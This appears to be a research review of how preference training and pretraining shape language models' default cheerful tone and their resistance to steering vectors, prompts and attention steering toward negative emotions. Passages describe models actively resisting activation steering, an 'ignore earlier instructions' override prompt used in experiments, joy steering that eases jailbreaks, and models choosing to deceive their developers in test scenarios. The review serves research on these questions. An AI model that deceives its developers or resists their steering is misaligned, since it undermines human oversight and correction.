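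But voters didn't always prefer the more pleasant tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65%. Arena suggests that this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and vote for the answers that do. The votes also can't isolate the effect of tone, since better answers may happen to be more cheerful.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older public dataset of paired answers with one in each pair marked as preferred, gives a weaker signal. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that features such as an answer's length and toxicity had only weak effects on their own, although adding four such features together improved the reward models' predictions. Toxicity is only a rough stand-in for an unpleasant tone, since an answer can be gloomy without being toxic.

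### What reward models learn

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer (about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models). Words such as "love" and "freedom" scored near the top. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, and in eight of the ten models the score rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative words.

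The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words then scored higher, and on average the models distinguished more sharply among negative words, although only five of the ten showed this clearly. These reward models therefore favour words that suit the question rather than pleasant words in general. Training on their scores could make a language model more cheerful when a prompt leaves the tone open and better at writing grimly when a user asks for it. But the test used single words, and naming something terrible is different from writing in an unpleasant tone.

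Reward models also differ in what they penalise. In one of the ten, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while in another they were mostly fragments of broken code. Christian and colleagues interpret the first as a sign of training for harmlessness and the second as a sign of training for helpfulness. Developers who use preference training could therefore discourage hostile language to very different degrees, which might partly explain why results differ so much between model families.

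Some patterns in a reward model's scores also come from before preference training. Reward models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, even after the researchers controlled for performance on a standard benchmark. Most of the models also scored more common words higher, which people's preferences would not obviously explain.

A reward model can also exaggerate a preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to judge answers put too much weight on superficial features such as length and lists, perhaps because of quirks in the training data. Such models could overweight a friendly tone in the same way.

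### How a small preference becomes a strong default

Preference training can turn a slight majority among raters into a much larger one in the model's answers. To see why, take the training objective for a single prompt, which is the expected reward minus the penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},\qquad \sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

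*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ has to be zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

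Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists and control theorists knew this formula long before researchers applied it to language models.

Now suppose that every pleasant answer to a prompt has reward $r_{+}$ and every unpleasant one has reward $r_{-}$. If $p$ is the share of pleasant answers, the formula becomes

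$$\ln\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}=\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{r_{+}-r_{-}}{\beta}$$

A reward gap of 0.2 means that raters chose the pleasant answer only 55% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, training on that gap adds 2 to the log-odds of a pleasant answer, so a model that gave pleasant answers 50% of the time now gives them 88% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the model's share of pleasant answers to 98%.

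If tone alone explained the 64% win rate of very positive answers over neutral ones on Chatbot Arena, the reward gap between the two tones would be about 0.58. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of that size would move a model from an even split between the two tones to giving very positive answers over 99% of the time.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is weak and the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring answers. Uncommon tones could then become rarer than the formula predicts.

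The formula would make a model gloomier if gloomy answers had higher rewards, and the same is true of DPO. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to steer models toward emotions, training on pairs such as an angry and a neutral answer to the same query. Any tendency toward pleasant answers therefore has to come from the preference data or the starting model.

### Why a cheerful default isn't resistance

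Let $\ell(s)$ be the log-odds of a pleasant answer when the user adds an instruction of strength $s$, and let $\Delta r(s)$ be the reward gap between pleasant and unpleasant answers to that prompt. From the formula above, the effect of the instruction after training is

$$\ell^{*}(s)-\ell^{*}(0)=\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(0)+\frac{\Delta r(s)-\Delta r(0)}{\beta}$$

If the reward gap is the same with and without the instruction, the last term is zero and the model is as responsive as before. Suppose an instruction to be gloomy lowers the log-odds of a pleasant answer by 2. Before training, it reduces the share of pleasant answers from 50% to 12%. After training, the same instruction reduces it from 88% to 50%. Someone who wants 12% now needs an instruction twice as strong, so the model seems harder to make gloomy, but only its baseline tendency toward pleasant answers has changed.

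The reward gap between pleasant and angry answers probably depends on the instruction, because raters tend to reward answers that do what the user asked. For example, they might favour pleasant answers by 0.2 when the user doesn't specify a tone, but angry ones by 0.2 when the user asks for anger.

| | Pleasant answers, no request | Pleasant answers, anger requested | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
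| Before training | 50% | 27% | −1 |
| After training, $\beta=0.1$ | 88% | 5% | −5 |

Training makes this model more cheerful by default and five times as responsive to a request for anger. It would make the model harder to steer toward negative tones only if raters favoured pleasant answers more strongly when the user asked for an unpleasant one. That is plausible for requests to abuse someone, where raters may reward a refusal, but much less plausible for a request for a sad poem.

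The formula can't predict how a model will respond to a steering vector, since training usually doesn't involve one. The response depends on how training produced the cheerful default. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding nearly the same direction to the model's final activations for every prompt. The log-odds between two next tokens change linearly with those activations. If the approximation were exact, DPO would therefore change the log-odds before steering, but not how much a vector added at the same point shifts them.

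A real loss of responsiveness would require a further change inside the model. Later layers might respond less to the steering vector or partly cancel it, or training might weaken the link between an internal representation of anger and the words that express it. Such a change might explain why Wang and colleagues could move Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations toward anger with little effect on its text.

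### Training GPT-2 to be positive

In an early experiment, *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) rewarded a small model, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, for writing positive text and then examined its internals. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the experiment tested the effect of rewarding positivity, not whether people prefer it. The average sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

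Training hardly changed the model's parameters. The components associated with negative words were still there, but overall they contributed less to the text than before. Strengthening the most negative components lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.43. Training had therefore made negative text less likely without removing the model's ability to write it.

This is better explained by a shift in the model's default tone than by a loss of its ability to produce other tones. Anand and Getzen don't report how the same intervention affected the original model, so we can't tell whether the trained model was less responsive to it. GPT-2 is also much smaller than current chat models, and training may change those in other ways.

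### Experiments on one-sided training

More recent experiments have directly tested whether training a model toward one side makes it harder to steer toward the other. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas between two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of each model toward each side of six such pairs of values. At intervals, they tested which action the model chose by default and whether it could follow an instruction to apply either value.

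The models were highly steerable in both directions at first. As training continued, they chose the trained side more often by default, and instructions to take the other side worked less well. Both effects extended to topics the training questions didn't cover. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model also reduced steerability.

This is the best evidence that preference training can produce something like resistance. However, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the desired answers, had the same effect. One-sided training of either kind is enough, so the effect isn't specific to preference training.

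The results also don't establish that the model became less responsive to instructions. Dierking and colleagues counted steering as successful when the requested action became more likely than the alternative. Suppose an instruction always shifts the log-odds by 3 toward the requested action. It will succeed if the log-odds initially favor the trained action by 2 and fail if they favor it by 5, although the model is equally responsive in both cases.

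When an instruction failed, the model usually also failed the simpler test of identifying the action that matched a description of the requested value. Only a small share of failures came from models that could identify the right action but chose the other one. Further training on the identification task alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved the default.

These findings suggest that the models failed more because they had trouble applying the description than because they refused to follow it. But a strong lean toward one answer could cause failures on both tests. The extra training might have reduced that lean, for example from log-odds of 5 to 2, which would restore steering without changing the default choice. Reporting the log-odds would settle this.

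Repeating the same experiment with cheerful and gloomy answers would be a good test of whether valence matters. If training suppresses negative tones more easily than positive ones, training a model to be cheerful should reduce its ability to sound gloomy more than training it to be gloomy reduces its ability to sound cheerful.

### Which stage of training matters

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of successive training stages. They trained base models on survey questions that divide groups such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers that matched each group. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Later stages used more fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

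They then tried to move Llama-3.1-8B's answers toward the opposing party in three ways: attributing that party's usual answer to a source, telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose that answer, and adding a steering vector. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched in models with two training stages.

| Lean after first stage | Lean after last stage | Attributed answer | Instruction | Steering vector |
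|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 9 | 39 | 30 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Republican | Democratic | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Neutral | Republican | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Republican | Republican | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Democratic | Republican | 2 | 6 | 23 |

Models with the same final lean could differ greatly in how easily they switched. Models that were neutral after the first stage generally switched more often than models that had already taken a side, even when a later stage had reversed their lean. The steering vector's result for models that went from Democratic to Republican was an exception. The method used in later stages explained little of the variation.

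In this experiment, resistance came mainly from the initial fine-tuning. If the same holds for tone, the cheerful example answers used in instruction tuning could cause more of the resistance than the later preference comparisons. But Liu and colleagues tested political opinions in multiple-choice form, and the models may have differed in confidence even when they chose the same answers.

They also found that DPO on evenly balanced data left a model close to its existing lean, and that removing a strong lean required data with a clear majority of opposing answers. This follows from the formula for the optimum, in which the best solution is the starting model if the rewards for both sides are equal. Supervised fine-tuning isn't tied to the starting model in this way, and a second round of it on balanced data brought every model back to about neutral. Balanced preference data would therefore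 not remove a cheerful lean that a model had learned during instruction tuning.

Another training-stage study does suggest that DPO, a form of preference training, may reduce steerability. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered the honesty of OLMo-3 7B at successive stages. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the steering score fell from 1.8 to 0.6 in the chat version and from 4.2 to 1.2 in the reasoning version. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, then lowered the score to 0.3 in the chat version but raised it to 6.4 in the reasoning version. The effects were small throughout, and the base model scored zero, possibly because it couldn't follow the test's instructions.

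Post-training as a whole can make models far more responsive to prompts. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. They counted how many times a model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one. Llama-3.1-8B did so 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as an instruct model. The base versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo also switched less than 4% as often as their instruct versions. Because these are counts rather than rates, part of the gap may come from base models answering fewer questions correctly without the cue.

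Post-training makes models respond more to many other cues, so any resistance to negative tones that it causes would be an exception. Jeong compared emotion vectors in four small base and instruct models and found no consistent drop in the response to negative vectors.

### Traits before and after post-training

Evidence for a change in default traits is stronger. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their instruct versions. The instruct models' answers scored lower on neuroticism and higher on agreeableness and openness. For most traits, their answers also varied less across repeated runs and standard system prompts.

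The paper reports that neuroticism drops by about one standard deviation, but this seems to be a misreading of the analysis, which used trait scores to predict whether a model was a base or an instruct model. The coefficient of −1.20 is the change in the log-odds of being an instruct model when neuroticism rises by one standard deviation, not the difference in neuroticism between the two groups. The direction of the change is still informative, but its size is uncertain.

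Small changes in wording have less effect on instruct models, though this lower variability doesn't necessarily mean that they resist steering. When the researchers told them to adopt a trait, their questionnaire answers moved strongly in the requested direction, but the same instructions had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour in other tasks, such as whether a model gave way to a user's opinion. The comparison also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

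Nor does post-training have the same effect on every family, as the opposite changes in Llama's and Qwen's OptimismBench scores showed.

Developers sometimes also use character training, which teaches a model chosen traits such as warmth or curiosity and can use example answers or preference comparisons. If a developer trains a model to be even-tempered, its calm default may reflect that decision more than raters' tastes.

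### Models without preference training

If preference training causes resistance to negative tones, models that never had it should be about as easy to steer in either direction. Older experiments on GPT-2, one such model, broadly support this. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared methods for making GPT-2's text positive or negative. Without steering, its continuations of neutral prompts were positive 50% of the time, so there was equal room to shift them in either direction.

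The table shows how often each method produced the intended sentiment, counting everything that the classifier didn't label positive as negative.

| Method | Neutral prompt, to positive | Neutral prompt, to negative | Negative prompt, to positive | Positive prompt, to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, large | 94.5 | 96.2 | 36.4 | 64.0 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 91.3 | 26.8 | 60.4 |
| LM-Steer, large | 90.7 | 92.0 | 41.2 | 45.2 |
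| PPLM | 52.7 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Further training | 77.2 | 66.7 | 14.2 | 12.6 |

DExperts and GeDi both adjust next-word probabilities, and DExperts does so using models trained on positive and negative text. LM-Steer changes the numbers that represent each output word, and PPLM changes the model's activations. All four methods worked at least slightly better toward negative sentiment than positive. Further training and two smaller versions of LM-Steer worked better toward positive sentiment. These results show no sign that models are generally harder to steer toward negative text.

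Even before preference training existed in its current form, some methods may have produced less fluent text when steering toward negative sentiment than toward positive. GeDi's negative text had a perplexity of 84, compared with 58 for its positive text. For the large version of LM-Steer, the figures were 58 and 41. With DExperts, both tones were equally fluent.

GPT-2 is an imperfect control because newer models differ from it in size, architecture and pretraining text as well as in preference training. Any of these differences could explain why some newer models are hard to steer toward negative tones.

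### Pretraining text as an alternative cause

Pretraining text alone can change a model's default behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. The ordinary base model chose a harmful option, such as deceiving its developers, in 45% of test scenarios. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. Adding the same amount of text about AI behaving badly raised the rate only to 51%.

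The effect persisted after the models received identical instruction tuning and DPO. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the favourable documents chose harmful options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested choices between two actions and didn't measure tone. But if pretraining can instil a lasting tendency to behave well, it could plausibly instil a lasting tendency to sound cheerful too.

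The experiment also showed a large asymmetry without any preference training. The favourable documents lowered the log-odds of a harmful choice by 2.1, while the unfavourable ones raised the log-odds by only 0.2. Chat models wrote both sets, and they may have written less convincing accounts of AI systems behaving badly.

Base models are also less useful as controls when chat models wrote or selected some of their pretraining text. Gupta and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier Qwen instruct models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Qwen2.5-7B was the only base model in their test that followed misleading cues about as readily as an instruct model, although they couldn't establish why. If preference training gave the earlier models a cheerful tone, the Qwen2.5 base models may have learned some of it during pretraining. Comparing them with their instruct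 versions would then understate the effect of preference training.

### A pull toward any default

Models may also be hard to steer away from whatever they usually do, whether or not the change involves valence. Language is a useful comparison because English text isn't more pleasant than Chinese text. *Steering the Language Axis* compared six models in this way, including the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model that was hard to steer away from English. The table gives the share of generated texts that were in the intended language and not badly repetitive.

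| Model and other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

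Steering toward English worked more often in all eight cases. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither steering direction consistently worked more often. In Qwen 3.5-2B, removing the language direction at the last layer while the model was writing Chinese reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. This model seems to default to English when the signal for another language disappears.

If tone works the same way, models should be hard to steer toward any tone far from their default, including pleasant ones such as giddy excitement, and two equally unusual tones should be about equally hard to reach. Preference training could still be an indirect cause, because it can help make a cheerful tone the default. A model trained to be gloomy should then be hard to steer toward cheerfulness.

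## What resistance means for control while a model runs

A model's pull toward a cheerful default tone, whatever its cause, is a problem for people who need the model to stay unpleasant, though it may look like a benefit to those who want to prevent unpleasant output. Both groups need to know how strong the pull is and which methods overcome it.

### Who needs negative output, and who wants it prevented

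Student therapists now practise on patients played by language models. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), one of 30 such patients is Katrina, a 24-year-old with depression and suicidal thoughts who plays down their severity and opens up only gradually. If she cheered up after two kind sentences, the exercise would mislead students. Doctors who practise breaking bad news also need simulated patients who don't cheer up too easily. *EmoPatient* (2026), on palliative care training, calls emotional authenticity central to realism and notes that earlier simulators mostly neglected how a patient's emotions change.

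Simulated patients seem to recover too fast. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared seven models playing depressed patients with crowd-sourced and acted conversations between people. The models' messages were mostly negative at first, but positive ones increased quickly within about four turns. By around turn 3, the models had also begun to leave the stage in which patients retell a problem without reflecting on it, while more than 40% of the human patients were still there after 16 turns.

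These models could write unhappy messages but didn't sustain the tone. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to safety training, but they didn't test base models. The simulated patients talked to an AI counsellor, whose supportiveness may have sped up their recovery, although the result was the same with a second counsellor model.

Other simulations show less of a problem. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), patients with depression expressed sadness and little positive emotion in all seven conditions, while those with an anxiety disorder expressed mainly fear. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients tend to answer like an average patient, and that larger models and better prompts reduce this tendency but don't eliminate it. A shortage of very bleak patients could therefore reflect a lack of variety more than a preference for pleasant tones.

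Simulated patients that are too cooperative can also mislead developers who use them to test AI therapists. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) notes that models without extra constraints often fail to portray a patient's resistance realistically. An AI therapist that looks effective with such patients may do worse with real ones.

Novelists need grief and menace, but model-written stories cluster at high pleasantness and low arousal, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in science fiction have more positive relationships when a model writes the story than when a human does. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) links some of the loss of emotion to post-training.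 In one of its examples, the emotional charge of a story's continuation was 49.4% for a human writer, 41.7% for a base model and 17.0% for a post-trained model. That measure combines pleasant and unpleasant emotion, so a low score may reflect a lack of joy as much as a lack of grief.

Reviews and forecasts need negative content more than a negative tone. A reviewer must be able to say when an argument is weak, and a forecaster must give discouraging facts their full weight.

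People who run services for children or distressed users may want to prevent the same text that a simulated patient should produce. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* recommends telling users when emotional steering is active, limiting its strength and restricting its use with vulnerable people. People who are lonely, stressed or very trusting of AI may be especially susceptible to it. The recommendations also cover pleasant tones, since a warm tone can also be used to manipulate people.

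### Recovery while steering continues

Most of the resistance described so far is passive, meaning the model's text changes less than the experimenter wanted. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe an active kind in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. A model starts to follow the steering, stops, generates text saying it made a mistake, and returns to the question while the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

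They gave five instruct models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they strengthened a feature for an unrelated concept at every token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for answering the question. Claude 4.5 Haiku then split each answer wherever the steered model openly restarted, and scored each attempt.

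Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. About half of these restarts improved the answer, so the headline rate of restarts that led to improvement is 3.8%. In one case, the model explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began again. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

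The four smaller Llama and Gemma models recovered in under 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Size may explain the difference between the smaller models and the 70-billion-parameter model, but they also differ in training and architecture. The measure does not count cases where a model returns to the topic without announcing it.

### How much the text itself explains

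A model might restart because of the off-topic text it has already written, without detecting the steering. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of Llama continue from the openings of these steered answers. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone can therefore cause a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

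In a second control, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether recent on-topic text is enough to keep the model on topic after a restart. They compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes, scored for relevance on a separate scale.

| Text written under steering | Relevance |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

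The on-topic passage accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction could be a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic passage. Selection may also contribute, because the paper counts an episode as resistance only if the restart improved the answer. The last row may therefore average only successes, while the second row includes continuations that failed.

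Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features associated with self-correction. Switching them off lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off randomly chosen features didn't lower it. Instructing the model to stop and return to the topic after drifting raised the rate to 14.8%.

The experiment shows that a model can recover from steering, but not that its resistance depends on whether the tone is positive or negative. The researchers steered the model off topic rather than toward a negative tone, and they excluded abstract features, which probably removed most moods. A model steered toward gloom might not restart, because a gloomy explanation of probability still answers the question. Researchers would have to steer the model toward gloom and cheer with equal strength and count the restarts to find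 out whether it recovers more often from gloom.

### Why a tone rises and then falls

Damage to the text limits steering more often than active recovery, which is rare. Bas and Novak found that a trait's expression rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, while coherence falls throughout.

A simple model explains the shape. Let $a$ be the strength at which half of the coherent texts have the intended tone, and $b$ the strength at which half of all texts are still coherent. If both follow $\sigma$, the S-shaped curve that converts reward gaps into preferences, the share of texts that are coherent and have the tone is

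$$T(s)=\sigma(s-a)\,\sigma(b-s)$$

The first factor rises with strength and the second falls. Their product peaks halfway between $a$ and $b$, where it equals $\sigma\big((b-a)/2\big)^2$. With $a=3$ and $b=7$, the peak is 78%, at a strength of 5. If the text breaks down at a lower strength, with $b=5$, the peak is only 53%, at a strength of 4. The coherent text responds identically in both cases, so a lower peak for anger than for joy could come entirely from the text breaking down at a lower strength.

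The best strength can also differ between tones. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* steered Qwen2.5 models and asked them to name their emotion. At a strength of 20, happiness ranked first at 29 of 88 layers and anger at 23. At a strength of 80, happiness ranked first at 19 layers and anger at 29. Happiness looks easier to induce at the lower strength and anger at the higher one.

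Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15 for their emotion vectors as a compromise between emotion and readability. But human raters found joy much stronger than sadness or anger at that setting, so using a single strength for every tone can produce clearly joyful text but barely angry text.

More examples allow stronger steering. When Bas and Novak built a vector for a vegan persona from few examples, its effect peaked at a low strength, while vectors built from more examples kept improving as strength increased. If a model refuses to write hostile examples, researchers could therefore end up with a vector that damages the text even at low strength. Steering reduces relevance as well as coherence. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

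### Side effects beyond the text

In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, an evaluation suite that compares a method's success at bringing out a concept with its side effects. The researchers tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested most methods on 500 concepts and used eleven measures of side effects, such as fluency, mathematics, social bias and willingness to answer harmful requests.

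No method that changes activations brought out concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. The method from *Steer Like the LLM* that imitates how a prompt changes activations came closest. At its best setting in the larger model, it raised concept scores by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered performance on the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

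That average gives every side effect equal weight, which is debatable, so the researchers also tried a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them for both models. When they favoured weightings dominated by a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore reasonably choose a different method.

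Reversing a vector can also change its side effects. In the smaller model, it removed the slight gains in general knowledge. The researchers think this suggests that the concept itself interacts with the ability, since a generic disturbance should do similar damage in both directions. They ran the reversal on only one test and one model, but the result suggests that a "more cheerful" vector may have different side effects when someone subtracts it to make a model gloomier.

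A vector that works well in English may also damage fluency more in other languages. In the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector increased concept expression about as much in four other languages as in English, but it lowered fluency by 0.58 on the two-point scale, compared with 0.26 in English. Prompting lowered fluency by less than 0.02 both in English and in the other languages.

SteerScope's concepts were mostly topics and kinds of content, not tones, so its ranking may not hold for emotions.

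### Prompts, vectors and attention on the same emotions

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compared prompts, vectors and attention steering on six emotions. Attention steering changes how much weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Their method, InstABoost, multiplies the weights of the instruction's tokens by a constant, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. If an instruction such as "respond angrily" receives 10% of the attention, a multiplier of 5 raises its share to 36%. SpotLight, an older method, guarantees the instruction a minimum share.

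The table gives the percentage of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that showed the target emotion, according to a classifier.

| Target emotion | No steering | Prompt | Difference-of-means vector | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 20 | 38 | 90 | 68 | 66 |
| Surprise | 0 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Anger | 0 | 70 | 54 | 100 | 78 |
| Sadness | 2 | 60 | 74 | 98 | 94 |
| Fear | 0 | 50 | 50 | 92 | 92 |
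| Disgust | 4 | 98 | 42 | 98 | 98 |

Joy was the hardest emotion to produce with a prompt but the easiest with a vector, so the same model seems to resist pleasant tones when prompted and unpleasant ones when steered with vectors. Classifier error may partly explain the low score for prompted joy. One joyful answer about the Mona Lisa is full of capital letters and squeals, which a classifier could mistake for surprise.

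Both attention methods beat the prompt alone for joy, anger, sadness and fear, and roughly matched it for surprise and disgust. They amplify an instruction the model can already follow, so their success doesn't show that its activations respond equally well to every emotion. At high strength, SpotLight could make the model express sadness but ignore the user's question.

In Gemma-7b-it, prompts worked 68% to 98% of the time, but the difference-of-means vector never exceeded 8% for any emotion. Text steered with this vector stayed almost as fluent as unsteered text, so the strengths tested may have been too low. A vector along a classifier's direction reached 34% for joy and 32% for sadness. The difference-of-means vector failed for joy as well as anger, so an experimenter who had tested only anger might have wrongly concluded that Gemma resists negative steering in particular.

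*Psychological Steering in LLMs* found a similar overall ranking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its main comparison averages over emotions. It scores fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Open-ended answers with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Prompt without examples | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
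| Strong vector at all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The strong vector beat every prompt on emotion but ruined the text. Vectors do have one practical advantage over prompts, because raising their strength increases the emotion smoothly, while words such as "slightly" and "intensely" in a prompt gave only partial control over intensity.

Better ways of finding steering vectors could narrow the gap. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) trained a steering module that shifted three models' internal emotion classification to the target emotion more than 80% of the time for most emotions. But that test measured the models' representations more than their writing, and a model can represent anger without sounding angry.

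### Resistance as a safety margin

Resistance to anger or cruelty might protect users when a prompt or an attacker pushes a model that way. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* found that steering Llama toward anger made its language more toxic, so a model that resisted anger would probably produce less abuse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that active recovery could also protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations.

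However, the protection has large gaps. An attacker can switch from steering to prompting, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never responded to an anger vector but nearly always answered angrily when asked to. Even Llama-3.3-70B failed to recover openly from more than 96% of attempts to steer it off topic, and under stronger steering its text degenerated and it recovered less often. Someone with access to the activations could also switch off the features that support recovery.

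The kinds of steering that models resist also don't match the kinds that do harm. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steering toward joy made Llama easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse restricted requests, whether the steering used a vector or a prompt. Steering toward anger modestly improved its protection of private information, perhaps because its answers became shorter and more guarded. In these tests, a filter that blocked steering toward anger but allowed steering toward joy would have let through the more dangerous change.

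The behaviours that Bas and Novak's vectors amplified most, such as hallucination, don't need an unpleasant tone. The most worrying replies in the Assistant Axis study were affectionate. Refusals that reappear in a model's reasoning protect against harmful requests, not a gloomy tone.

Finally, negative steering may meet no resistance in a model's activations. In all nine small models that Jeong tested, including the base model GPT-2, subtracting the calm vector moved the activations further than adding it did. The starting texts may have differed, and the measure doesn't cover the text the models wrote, but a developer can't count on resistance without testing for it.

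### Steering as a control

Another possible conclusion is that steering itself is a dependable control. If vectors can make a model cheerful, a company could add one to a customer-service bot to prevent hostile replies without retraining the model. Steering takes little compute and can be adjusted, and human raters notice its effects. Limiting how far activations can drift from the assistant's usual range has also reduced harmful answers without lowering scores on tests of ability.

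But the company in this example would be adding joy, the emotion that made Llama easier to jailbreak. Steering toward agreeableness with a vector also made the model more likely to endorse stereotypes, and both joy and anger made it less likely to correct a false claim in a question. The company would miss all of these effects if it checked only that the bot sounds friendly.

Resistance can also interfere with a developer's own steering. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, a model cannot distinguish beneficial steering from hostile steering, so a mechanism that resists an attacker's vector could also resist one meant to keep the model honest. They have not tested recovery from steering toward harm or honesty.

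On current evidence, a prompt is the better starting point for controlling tone, and a steering vector is worth adding when the strength has to be adjustable. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* recommends low strengths and few layers by default, and a separate safety evaluation after every change in steering. For a simulated patient, that evaluation should last as long as a real session, because a model that sounds depressed in its first message may no longer sound that way by its fourth.
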